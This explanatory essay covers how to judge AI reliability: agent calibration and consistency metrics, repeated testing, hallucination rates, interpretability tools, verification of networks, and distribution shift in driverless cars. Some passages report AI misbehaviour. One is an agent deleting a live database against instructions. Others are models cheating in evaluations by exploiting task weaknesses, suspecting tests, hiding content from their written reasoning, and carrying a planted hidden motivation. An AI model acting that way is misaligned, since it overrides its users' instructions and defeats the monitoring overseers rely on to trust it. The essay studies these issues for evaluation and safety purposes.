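The uniform agent is perfectly calibrated, since it succeeds on 70% of the tasks to which it assigns 70% confidence. But its confidence doesn't distinguish the 30 wrong results from the rest, so the user has to check all 100 or accept the errors. The discerning agent is less well calibrated, because 95% is slightly too low for tasks it always gets right and 30% is much too high for tasks it always gets wrong. But a user who checks only the 30 results with confidence below 50% will catch every failure.

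The discerning agent gets a better Brier score because the score reflects both properties. The score also rewards honest estimates. If the true chance of success is *p* and the agent states *c*, the expected score is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *c* equals *p*. The second term depends only on how hard the task is for that agent. An agent that succeeds on 99% of tasks and states 99% confidence on each would have a Brier score of about 0.01, even though, like the uniform agent, it cannot pick out its failures. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but their overall measure of predictability is the Brier score alone, which can improve simply because a model gets more answers right.

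The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. This score is kept separate from the overall reliability score, but it can still hide a rare disaster because it is an average. An agent with seven minor violations in 100 tasks scores 0.9825, and so does an agent with three minor violations and one severe one. A company that fears deleted databases should therefore count severe violations separately. Aviation regulators do something like this when they set a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

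### Tests of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues applied these metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA contains 165 questions that may require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and changes a database of bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

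Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a provider allowed it, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in a model's output, so the remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding errors and server load. They then had a language model rewrite each task in five ways, using typos and abbreviations like those of real users. One question about Paris became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" They also renamed data fields, changed date formats, and introduced faults such as timeouts into 20% of the calls to software tools. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model checked whether the agent had broken any rules.

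Accuracy rose steadily across the two years of releases, but overall reliability rose much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench makes consistent behaviour easier because it allows fewer actions, though they don't rule out other explanations.

Calibration and safety improved most. Older models were often highly confident about tasks they had failed, while the confidence of recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, came much closer to their success rates. Recent models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

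Outcome consistency remained low, even for the most capable models. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So on open-ended tasks, recent models have moved towards the uniform agent, whose user learns how often it succeeds overall but not which answers to check.

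Robustness depended on what the researchers changed. Most models scored close to the maximum after tool faults and format changes, but rewording the requests caused large drops for several models on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that agents cope better with technical failures than with a casually worded request. However, the fault test may have been milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test program retries a faulty call up to three times before it passes an error to the agent. The first retry has a 30% chance of succeeding, the second 50% and the third 70%. Only about one fault in ten would remain after all three retries, so an agent would see an error in about 2% of its calls.

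The errors in τ-bench show how much the measurements depend on the test. Agents seemed less well calibrated when the researchers included the faulty tasks, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and with only 26 tasks on τ-bench, one task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. The researchers ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another might give different results. The language model that judged safety also makes mistakes. Switching off randomness may have made agents look more consistent than they are with the settings that give the best accuracy. Pan and colleagues warn more generally that rankings of agents change with the choice of tasks,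 the mix of difficulty and the judge, so a score depends on the test as well as the model.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics could have given warning of real incidents, such as when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and when a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The argument is plausible, but they matched the metrics to the incidents afterwards. A stronger test would be to score agents before release and see whether those with low scores cause more incidents.

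### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Greater capability alone does not guarantee reliability, because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the erratic and steady agents do. A model that got everything right would be perfectly consistent, and it would be perfectly calibrated if it attached 100% confidence to every answer. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep devising harder tasks as models improve.

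In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

The objection does become stronger as accuracy rises. An agent with an average accuracy of 90% can have an outcome consistency as low as 0.64, but at 99% accuracy the minimum is 0.96, so agents' scores can differ less. The practical difference can still be large if people use the agent often enough. Suppose an agent is 99% accurate and a company gives it the same randomly chosen task 100 times. If its failures are random, it has a 37% chance of succeeding every time. If it always fails the same 1% of tasks and succeeds on the rest, the chance is 99%. Greater capability therefore makes consistency less important for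 a few attempts, but a company that runs an agent thousands of times a day still needs to measure it.

How much reliability an agent needs also depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to a programmer who reviews its code, but unacceptable if it acts alone. More consistency isn't always better, since someone who asks for party ideas five times probably doesn't want the same list each time.

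### Easy questions, asked again and again

Repeated testing makes a difference even on questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions about text and images. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

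The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when the researchers gave credit for a family of related versions of a question if a model could succeed within four tries. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and related versions, the five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the highest scorer on this stricter measure. Across all 18 models, scores with retries were 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than scores for consistent success.

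Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that makes random errors on 3% of its answers has only an 89% chance of getting four in a row right, so a lower consistency score does not necessarily reveal a new weakness. It does give a better idea of what to expect from a process that repeats the same kind of step many times. The perfect scores with retries suggest that the best models' remaining errors come mostly from inconsistency rather than a complete inability to do the task.

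The scores do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd to a person, so ordinary easy questions would probably produce fewer errors. They also limited the exam to single questions without outside tools, so it doesn't cover agents that carry out long tasks.

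Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols. A warehouse manager who trusts a model to sort written complaints therefore has little reason to assume that it can count the boxes in a photograph.

### Guessing instead of declining

When a model cannot answer a question, the most reliable response is to decline. Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess instead, using a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The company defines a model's hallucination rate as how often it answered wrongly instead of declining, among all the questions it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort.

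A model can know many facts and still guess when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers to factual questions among the models tested, and it was the most consistent model on Humanity's First Exam. Yet it guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer. A low guessing rate is not enough either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis (2026) therefore scores correct answers and not guessing separately in its overall index, with weights of 10% and 5%.

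Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a knowledgeable model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, and declines the others. It gives 236 wrong answers, so about 72% of its answers are right. A cautious model answers only 500 correctly but guesses wrongly on just 10% of the rest. It gives 50 wrong answers, so about 91% of its answers are right. The knowledgeable model therefore gives 100 more correct answers and 186 more wrong ones. If declining does neither good nor harm, the cautious model is better when a wrong answer does more than about 54% as much harm as a correct answer does good.

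## What looking inside a model adds to its track record

Two machines can pass the same tests and work in different ways. Suppose the warehouse tests two learned brakes on the same 10,000 images of people in the lane, and both signal a stop every time. One brake responds to the shape of a human body, and the other responds to the reflective vests that everyone in the images is wearing. When a visitor in a dark coat steps into the lane, only the first brake stops the cart.

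The second brake's fault is an example of what researchers call shortcut learning, in which a network learns to rely on a cue that goes along with the right answer in its training examples but may not elsewhere. More images of workers in vests would never expose the shortcut. If the manager first thought it equally likely that a brake relied on vests or on bodies, she should still think so after 10,000 successes on such images, because either kind of brake would have succeeded.

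Even an imperfect inspection of the network could change her mind. Suppose an inspection tool reports "vests" for 80% of the networks that rely on vests and for 10% of those that rely on bodies. If it reports "vests" for this brake, the probability that the brake relies on them rises from 50% to 89%. She then knows to test the brake on a few photographs of people in coats, which will settle the question.

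Anthropic found a similar fault in an early version of its language model Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers looked for the cause in the model's internal activity. In one conversation, that activity suggested that the model had inferred from slight, misleading cues that the user's first language was Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They eventually found faulty training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language. Guessing a user's first language would have helped the model match those examples.

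A poor test score can also have more than one cause. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack, and then test it with a set of questions. A model that has lost the knowledge may score the same as one that still has it but no longer produces it when asked, so a developer who looked only at the scores could easily mistake one for the other. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined individual neurons, the computing units of a network, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

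High scores can mislead in the same way. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. As AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains, a model may seem to have a skill because it completed a difficult task, when it exploited a weakness in the task or its surroundings. The model might fail if someone fixed that weakness.

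### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is the easiest evidence to collect about a model's process because anyone with access to it can read it. Pan and colleagues define the reliability of reasoning as the probability that a system, used repeatedly under stated conditions, reaches its conclusions through steps that meet four requirements. The steps must follow from the available information, rest on checked sources rather than invented premises, and adequately account for the task's constraints. Separate attempts must also not contradict each other when the system's output expresses certainty. By this definition, a correct answer reached through invalid steps counts as a failure.

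A bad method can have a perfect record. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Crossing out the shared digit also works for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. If a teacher set only those four fractions, the student would get full marks, but she would then reduce 12/24 to 1/4 instead of 1/2. A teacher who read her working would spot the bad method before it produced a wrong answer.

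A model's written steps are weaker evidence than the student's because they don't always accurately reflect the process that produced the answer. Researchers call reasoning that does "faithful". Reasoning can be valid without being faithful. For example, a model handling refunds might reject a claim because the customer has a foreign-sounding name, then justify the rejection with an argument from the returns policy that an auditor could check step by step without finding an error.

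One way to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to add a hint to a question and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a model chooses answer B in 20 of 100 attempts at a multiple-choice question, but in 80 of 100 after researchers add a sentence saying that a professor favours B. The hint seems to account for about 60 of those 80 answers. If the reasoning mentions the professor in only 25 of the 80, the hint probably changed at least 35 answers without appearing in the reasoning.

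The researchers can't tell which 35 answers those were, since the model would sometimes have chosen B anyway. A model that always mentioned the professor could still give a false account of how it used the hint. Pan and colleagues warn against treating a passed faithfulness check as a guarantee, because a model can produce a fluent explanation after it has already reached its answer.

People can still learn something useful from an incomplete account of a model's reasoning. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that researchers should care about whether an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. This is a lower standard than full faithfulness, because a reader who wants to know whether an agent plans to delete a database doesn't need to know how it chose each word. According to the paper, earlier work had shown that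 reading the chain of thought helps people catch models that exploit flaws in the scoring of their training tasks. It also warns that this evidence may be fragile. For example, developers who penalise long reasoning during training encourage a model to compress or omit steps.

One reason to trust models' written reasoning, that they need it to solve hard problems, is getting weaker. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any steps. *AI Learns "Mental Arithmetic"* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

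A model that can work without writing may still write honestly when it does write. The result shows only that readers can no longer assume that a model had to write down the difficult parts. AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Newer models were better at this, but they had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words, so written reasoning may remain more informative for long tasks. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave such content out in ordinary use, without explicit instructions to do so. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports these results, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

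### Reading a network's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from the numbers inside it. As a network processes a sentence or an image, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A probe is a small program that learns to detect one concept from these lists. To build a probe that detects people, researchers would collect activations from images with and without people and train the probe to tell the two groups apart.

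Suppose an activation has two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and training produces a probe that reports a person whenever 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ is more than 1. The probe reports a person for an image with the activation (0.9, 0.3), which scores 1.5, but not for one with the activation (0.4, 0.2), which scores 0.6. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the probe does the same kind of calculation.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The brake network might contain a clear signal for human bodies and still base its decision on vests. The probe can also learn a shortcut. If everyone in its training images wears a vest, it may detect vests rather than bodies. It would then have the same fault as the brake, and its results would falsely reassure the manager.

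Researchers also have to choose in advance which concept a probe detects, so a probe for people would not help a manager who had never thought of vests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, the natural language autoencoder, avoids this by turning activations into ordinary text. The method starts with three copies of a language model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbaliser, learns to turn an activation into a short text, and the third, the reconstructor, learns to turn that text back into an activation without seeing the original. Training reduces the average of ‖*h* − *r*(*z*)‖², the squared distance between two lists of numbers, the original activation *h* and the reconstruction *r*(*z*) made from the text *z*.

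The reasoning is that if another model can rebuild the activation from the text, the text must contain much of the information in the activation. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which would be 0 if the reconstructor always guessed the average activation and 1 if it were always exactly right. Their trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average, and the missing information could include the fact an inspector most needs.

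This score does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training the verbaliser on summaries of ordinary text and then penalising it for drifting too far. They need other evidence to show that the text describes something the network uses.

In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, the verbaliser, which turns the model's activations into text, mentioned "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. The researchers edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and the most common new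 endings were "mouse" and "house". This suggests that the text had identified something that affected the rhyme, although the technique worked only about half the time.

The method also helped an automated auditor find a fault that researchers had planted in a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation, which led to dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. The auditor had to find the single motivation behind these habits without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% without it, even when given other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still missed the motivation about six times in seven.

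The explanations are sometimes wrong. The explanation of the couplet included a phrase about wearing a white jacket that isn't in the original. Readers can catch that kind of error by checking the input, but claims about a model's unspoken reasoning are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations often get the general theme right and the details wrong. A claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the explanations for several neighbouring pieces of text, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

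Using the verbaliser also takes a lot of computation and reading, because it writes hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation. If it wrote 300 for each token in a 10,000-token transcript, inspecting that one conversation would require generating and reading three million tokens.

### From full explanation to partial tools

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on the more ambitious goal of breaking networks down into understandable parts and describing how those parts produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Models have already done harmful things, such as attacking real computer systems, and investigators need to know why. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2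 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its steps.

Researchers have also struggled to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but have had more success translating its activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for working models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards solving particular safety problems.

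Someone who has to judge a machine's reliability loses less from this change than it may seem. The warehouse manager needs to know whether the brake relies on vests, and she can find out without an explanation of every neuron. Philosophers who say people can justifiably rely on an opaque process would agree. But a partial tool can't rule out other shortcuts in the brake, as a complete explanation could.

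### When a model suspects a test

Test results are a poorer guide to a model's behaviour in ordinary use if the model can tell when it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test record shows only how it behaves when it has that suspicion.

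Some of this suspicion never appears in a model's writing. Anthropic used its text explanations to look for this suspicion in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. Claude never wrote that it suspected a test, but the explanations showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time. On a popular set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. In real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, it was less than 1%.

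Nobody can check these percentages against what the model "believed", so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed as it should. When they rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic, signs of suspicion became less common. This is good evidence that the tool detects something related to suspicion, but weaker evidence that 16% is the right figure.

Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, argues that a system capable of deception could appear harmless during tests and act differently afterwards if it could tell when it was being tested. It wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal activity so that they can steer it, as testers did with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. For example, evaluators might weaken the internal signs that a model suspects a test and check whether it starts to break rules. If its behaviour stayed the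 same, its good record would be more convincing. Suspicion alone doesn't show that a model acts differently, since it may suspect a test and still do what it would have done anyway.

### Proofs about a network

Engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove that a network will behave correctly for every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tried. If *f* is the network, *X* the region of inputs and *S* the set of safe outputs, the proof shows that *f*(*x*) is in *S* for every *x* in *X*. Even a small region contains far more inputs than anyone could test.

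A very small brake network shows how such a proof can work. It receives a reading *a* from a left sensor and a reading *b* from a right sensor, both between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for a larger obstacle. It then calculates:

- *h*₁ = max(0, 2*a* + *b* − 1)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *a* − *b*)
- *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The cart brakes if *y* is at least 0.5. The engineer wants to prove that it brakes whenever *a* is between 0.8 and 1 and *b* is between 0.6 and 0.8. She can do this with interval bounds, working out the lowest and highest possible values at each step. The lowest value of 2*a* + *b* − 1 is 1.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 1.2, and the highest is 2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.8. Similarly, *a* − *b* lies between 0 and 0.4. So *y* is at least 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the cart always brakes in this region.

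The method has problems if she allows *a* to be as low as 0.6. The table gives the bounds for three ranges of *a*, with *b* between 0.6 and 0.8 in each case.

| Range of *a* | Bounds on *h*₁ | Bounds on *h*₂ | Bounds on *y* | Proof that the cart brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.8 | Yes |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.8 | No |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.4 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes |

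The proof fails for the second row even though the brake is safe there. The true minimum of *y* for that range is 0.8, but the method combines the lowest *h*₁, which occurs when *a* is 0.6, with the highest *h*₂, which occurs when *a* is 1. The sensor can't give both readings at once. The engineer can fix this by splitting the range in two, because the proof works for the first and third rows, which together cover everything from 0.6 to 1.

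Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and halving the range of each one would produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ regions. A verifier can instead split by whether each max(0, …) unit outputs zero or a positive number, but 30 such units already allow more than a billion combinations. For a network with thousands of units, the verifier must therefore find bounds that rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. If its bounds are too loose, it may fail to prove that a safe network is safe.

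It is also hard to describe the right region of inputs. An engineer can specify every image that differs from a given photograph by a small change in each pixel, but she has no comparable formula for every image that contains a person. The brake that relies on vests might pass a proof about small pixel changes to photographs of workers in vests and still fail to stop for a visitor in a coat. For language models, it is also hard to define which outputs are safe.

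Even a perfect proof covers only the part of the process it describes. In the small example, the proof guarantees that the network signals the cart to brake when the readings are in the stated range, but a dirty sensor might not give such a reading when someone is in the lane, and worn pads might not stop the cart.

### Evidence about the tools

People who rely on inspection need to know how often it is right. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. Small changes to a tool can alter its results. The Jacobian lens, for example, reads concepts out of a model's middle layers by measuring how small changes in one part of the network affect another, averaged over many pieces of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of these texts add enough noise to corrupt the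 average. A new version, which largely discards the groups of texts that give poor results, was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Someone using the old version might have concluded that a step was missing when the tool had failed to detect it.

Researchers can measure a tool's reliability by planting a fault in a model and counting how often auditors find it, as Anthropic did with the hidden motivation. Finding a fault can be much stronger evidence than finding nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motivation, and an audit finds such motivations 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds one, the developer can be sure it is there, but if it finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 46%.

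These figures would hold only for motivations about as hard to find as the planted one. A fault that arises by accident in training may be easier to detect, or much harder. An inspection tool has its own operating envelope, so its record on planted faults may not carry over to accidental ones, just as the brake's record with vests did not carry over to coats.

An inspector can rely less on the tool if she uses it to choose new tests of behaviour. If the tool suggests that the brake relies on vests, she can check this with photographs of people in coats, even if the tool is often wrong. The developers who suspected a problem with Claude's training data could likewise check by looking at the data. Suspicions about rare or hidden behaviour are harder to check this way, particularly if the model may recognise the new test as well.

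## Why reliability in one environment may not carry over to another

The warehouse brake that relies on reflective vests will begin to fail if the company gives tours to visitors in ordinary coats, even though the brake itself hasn't changed. A machine's overall failure rate depends on both how often each situation occurs and how well the machine performs in it.

Engineers can write this as a sum. If P(*s*) is the share of uses that happen in situation *s*, and P(failure | *s*) is the probability of failure in that situation, then

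P(failure) = Σ P(*s*) × P(failure | *s*)

Suppose a driverless car fails once every 100,000 miles on dry roads and once every 100 miles on flooded ones. The table shows how many failures to expect in a million miles.

| Share of miles on flooded roads | Failures on dry roads | Failures on flooded roads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 500 | 509.5 |

The same car fails about 46 times as often in the second row. An engineer who studied the failures from the drier period would probably try to improve how the car drives on dry roads, where ten of the eleven failures happened. If she cut the failure rate there to a tenth, total failures would fall from 11 to 2 in the drier period, but only from about 510 to 501 in the wetter one.

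An average failure rate is therefore valid only for the mix of situations that produced it. The separate rates are more useful to a new customer, who can weight them by how often each situation occurs locally. For example, a city where 1% of miles are flooded should expect about 110 failures per million miles. But the tester may not know the separate rates well. A million miles in the drier period include only 100 flooded ones, so the flooded-road rate would be based on about one failure.

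### How environments change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those in which it now operates. The flood season is an example of the simplest kind, in which familiar situations become more or less common. The failure rate in each situation stays the same, so anyone who knows the new frequencies can recalculate the overall rate.

Another kind of shift changes the correct response to the same input. Drivers in most of the United States may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City they generally may not. A car that learned the usual rule would make mistakes there even if it recognised every red light. A police officer directing traffic can also change the right response to a light. In November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled its software to improve how its cars respond to such officers.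 Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. A car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer.

When a machine meets a wholly new situation, nobody can calculate its overall failure rate, because nobody knows how often it fails in that situation. Knowing how the machine works may support a guess, as it did for the warehouse cart that stops whenever its program can't identify what the camera sees.

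Environments can also change in response to the machine. Suppose the good warehouse brake fails once in 20,000 uses when a worker steps out three metres ahead of the cart, and once in 100 when the distance is one metre. While the workers are cautious, only 50 of the year's 10,000 crossings are at one metre, and the brake fails about once a year. Because of its good record, the workers come to trust the brake and take more risks, until 1,000 crossings a year are at one metre. The brake then fails about ten times a year. Tests with dummies would not have predicted this increase, because dummies don't change their behaviour in response to the brake's record.

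Moving to a new city can bring several of these changes at once, which is a problem for insurers who must set a price before the cars have driven there. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, models the expected number of claims per million miles, λ, as

log λ = β₀ + *x*β + α + γ + δ

Here β₀ is a baseline and *x* stands for measurable features, such as the density of junctions and the share of driving in rain or fog. The other terms adjust for the city (α), the software version (γ) and the combination of the two (δ). The model includes δ because software trained mainly on the streets of Phoenix, for example, may do worse in San Francisco, where junctions are denser.

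Jang applied the model to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas. The model estimates each city's crash rate by combining the city's own record, which got a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, with the general pattern. In a simplified version, a city with 8 crashes per million miles, a weight of 0.3 and an overall average of 5 gets an estimate of about 5.8. Pooling the cities predicted crashes much better than treating each one separately, so experience in one city does help predict crashes in another. It is harder to know which cities resemble each other in the ways that matter. Jang proposes a measure of similarity, but calculates that cars would have to operate in about twelve cities before its advantage showed up in the data.

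### Operating envelopes and their edges

An operator can deal with a dangerous situation by keeping the machine out of it. For driverless cars, engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain, which may specify areas, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Waymo describes its cars as "Level 4" on a widely used scale of automation. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Level 4 car does all the driving, and no human has to be ready to take over, but only in particular areas or conditions.

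A company can easily enforce a geographic limit by drawing a boundary on a map and refusing any trip that crosses it. Limits that depend on changing conditions, such as floods and lane closures, are harder to enforce. A car that may not drive through floods needs a way to learn that a road has flooded early enough to stay out of the water.

The flooded-road example shows how accurate this recognition has to be. Suppose customers request a million miles of travel in the flood season, and the company or the car recognises and avoids a share *r* of the flooded miles. The expected number of failures is 9.5 + 500(1 − *r*). Avoiding 90% of the flooded miles would still leave about 60 failures. To get back to the original 11, the company would have to avoid 99.7%. These figures assume that stopping or turning round does no harm, and that the missed floods are no worse than the recognised ones, though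 deep water on a dark road may be both harder to recognise and more dangerous.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio approached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on, according to Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into a creek, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect.

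Waymo left the cause field blank in its filing, but the sequence of events narrows the possible causes. The car detected the water, so its sensors worked at least in part. It slowed, so the warning reached the part of the system that controls speed. The failure probably came between these steps, when the software determined whether to stop or continue.

The software may have underestimated the chance that the water was too deep, or it may have estimated that chance correctly but required too much certainty before stopping. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, because another driver may hit the car from behind. Suppose that stopping does one unit of harm on average and entering impassable water does 100. The car should then stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable exceeds 1%. Software that waited until the chance reached 50% would drive into many floods, even if its estimates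 were accurate. The filing limits the defect to higher-speed roads, which could mean that the software gave too much weight to the danger of stopping or that it had too little time to judge the depth.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from operating at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This interim remedy meant the cars would encounter flooded roads less often, but it did not make them better at handling those roads. It also depended on the company knowing where floods were likely. That may have been feasible in San Antonio, where two flash flood warnings were in effect that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*.

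A month later, a storm in Atlanta flooded streets before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood alert. Another empty Waymo car drove into the water and got stuck. The journalist Rachael Knudsen was riding in a different Waymo, and her account in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026) describes three failures in one trip. The car pulled over for safety into a flooded car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. It then entered a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water and got stuck again. If she is right about the speed, the car may not have detected the second flood, which would be a different fault from the one in San Antonio.

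Waymo told the newspaper that weather alerts are only one of the inputs it monitors. It did not answer when asked how its cars would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. A weather forecast would not predict such a flood, so the car would have to detect it on the spot.

A car that recognises floodwater can still obstruct traffic. During a storm in San Francisco in November 2026, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). A passenger elsewhere in the city reported that his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. Waymo suspended the service for the rest of the day.

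According to NHTSA, Waymo also restricted freeway driving while it worked on its software, because it had found that its cars might enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. A ban on all freeways is much easier to enforce than a ban on closed lanes, but it also prevents trips on freeways that are open.

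### Cars that passed school buses

A stopped school bus is another rare situation in which Waymo's cars failed repeatedly. Texas law requires drivers to wait while the bus displays its stop signals, but in autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped and then set off too early.

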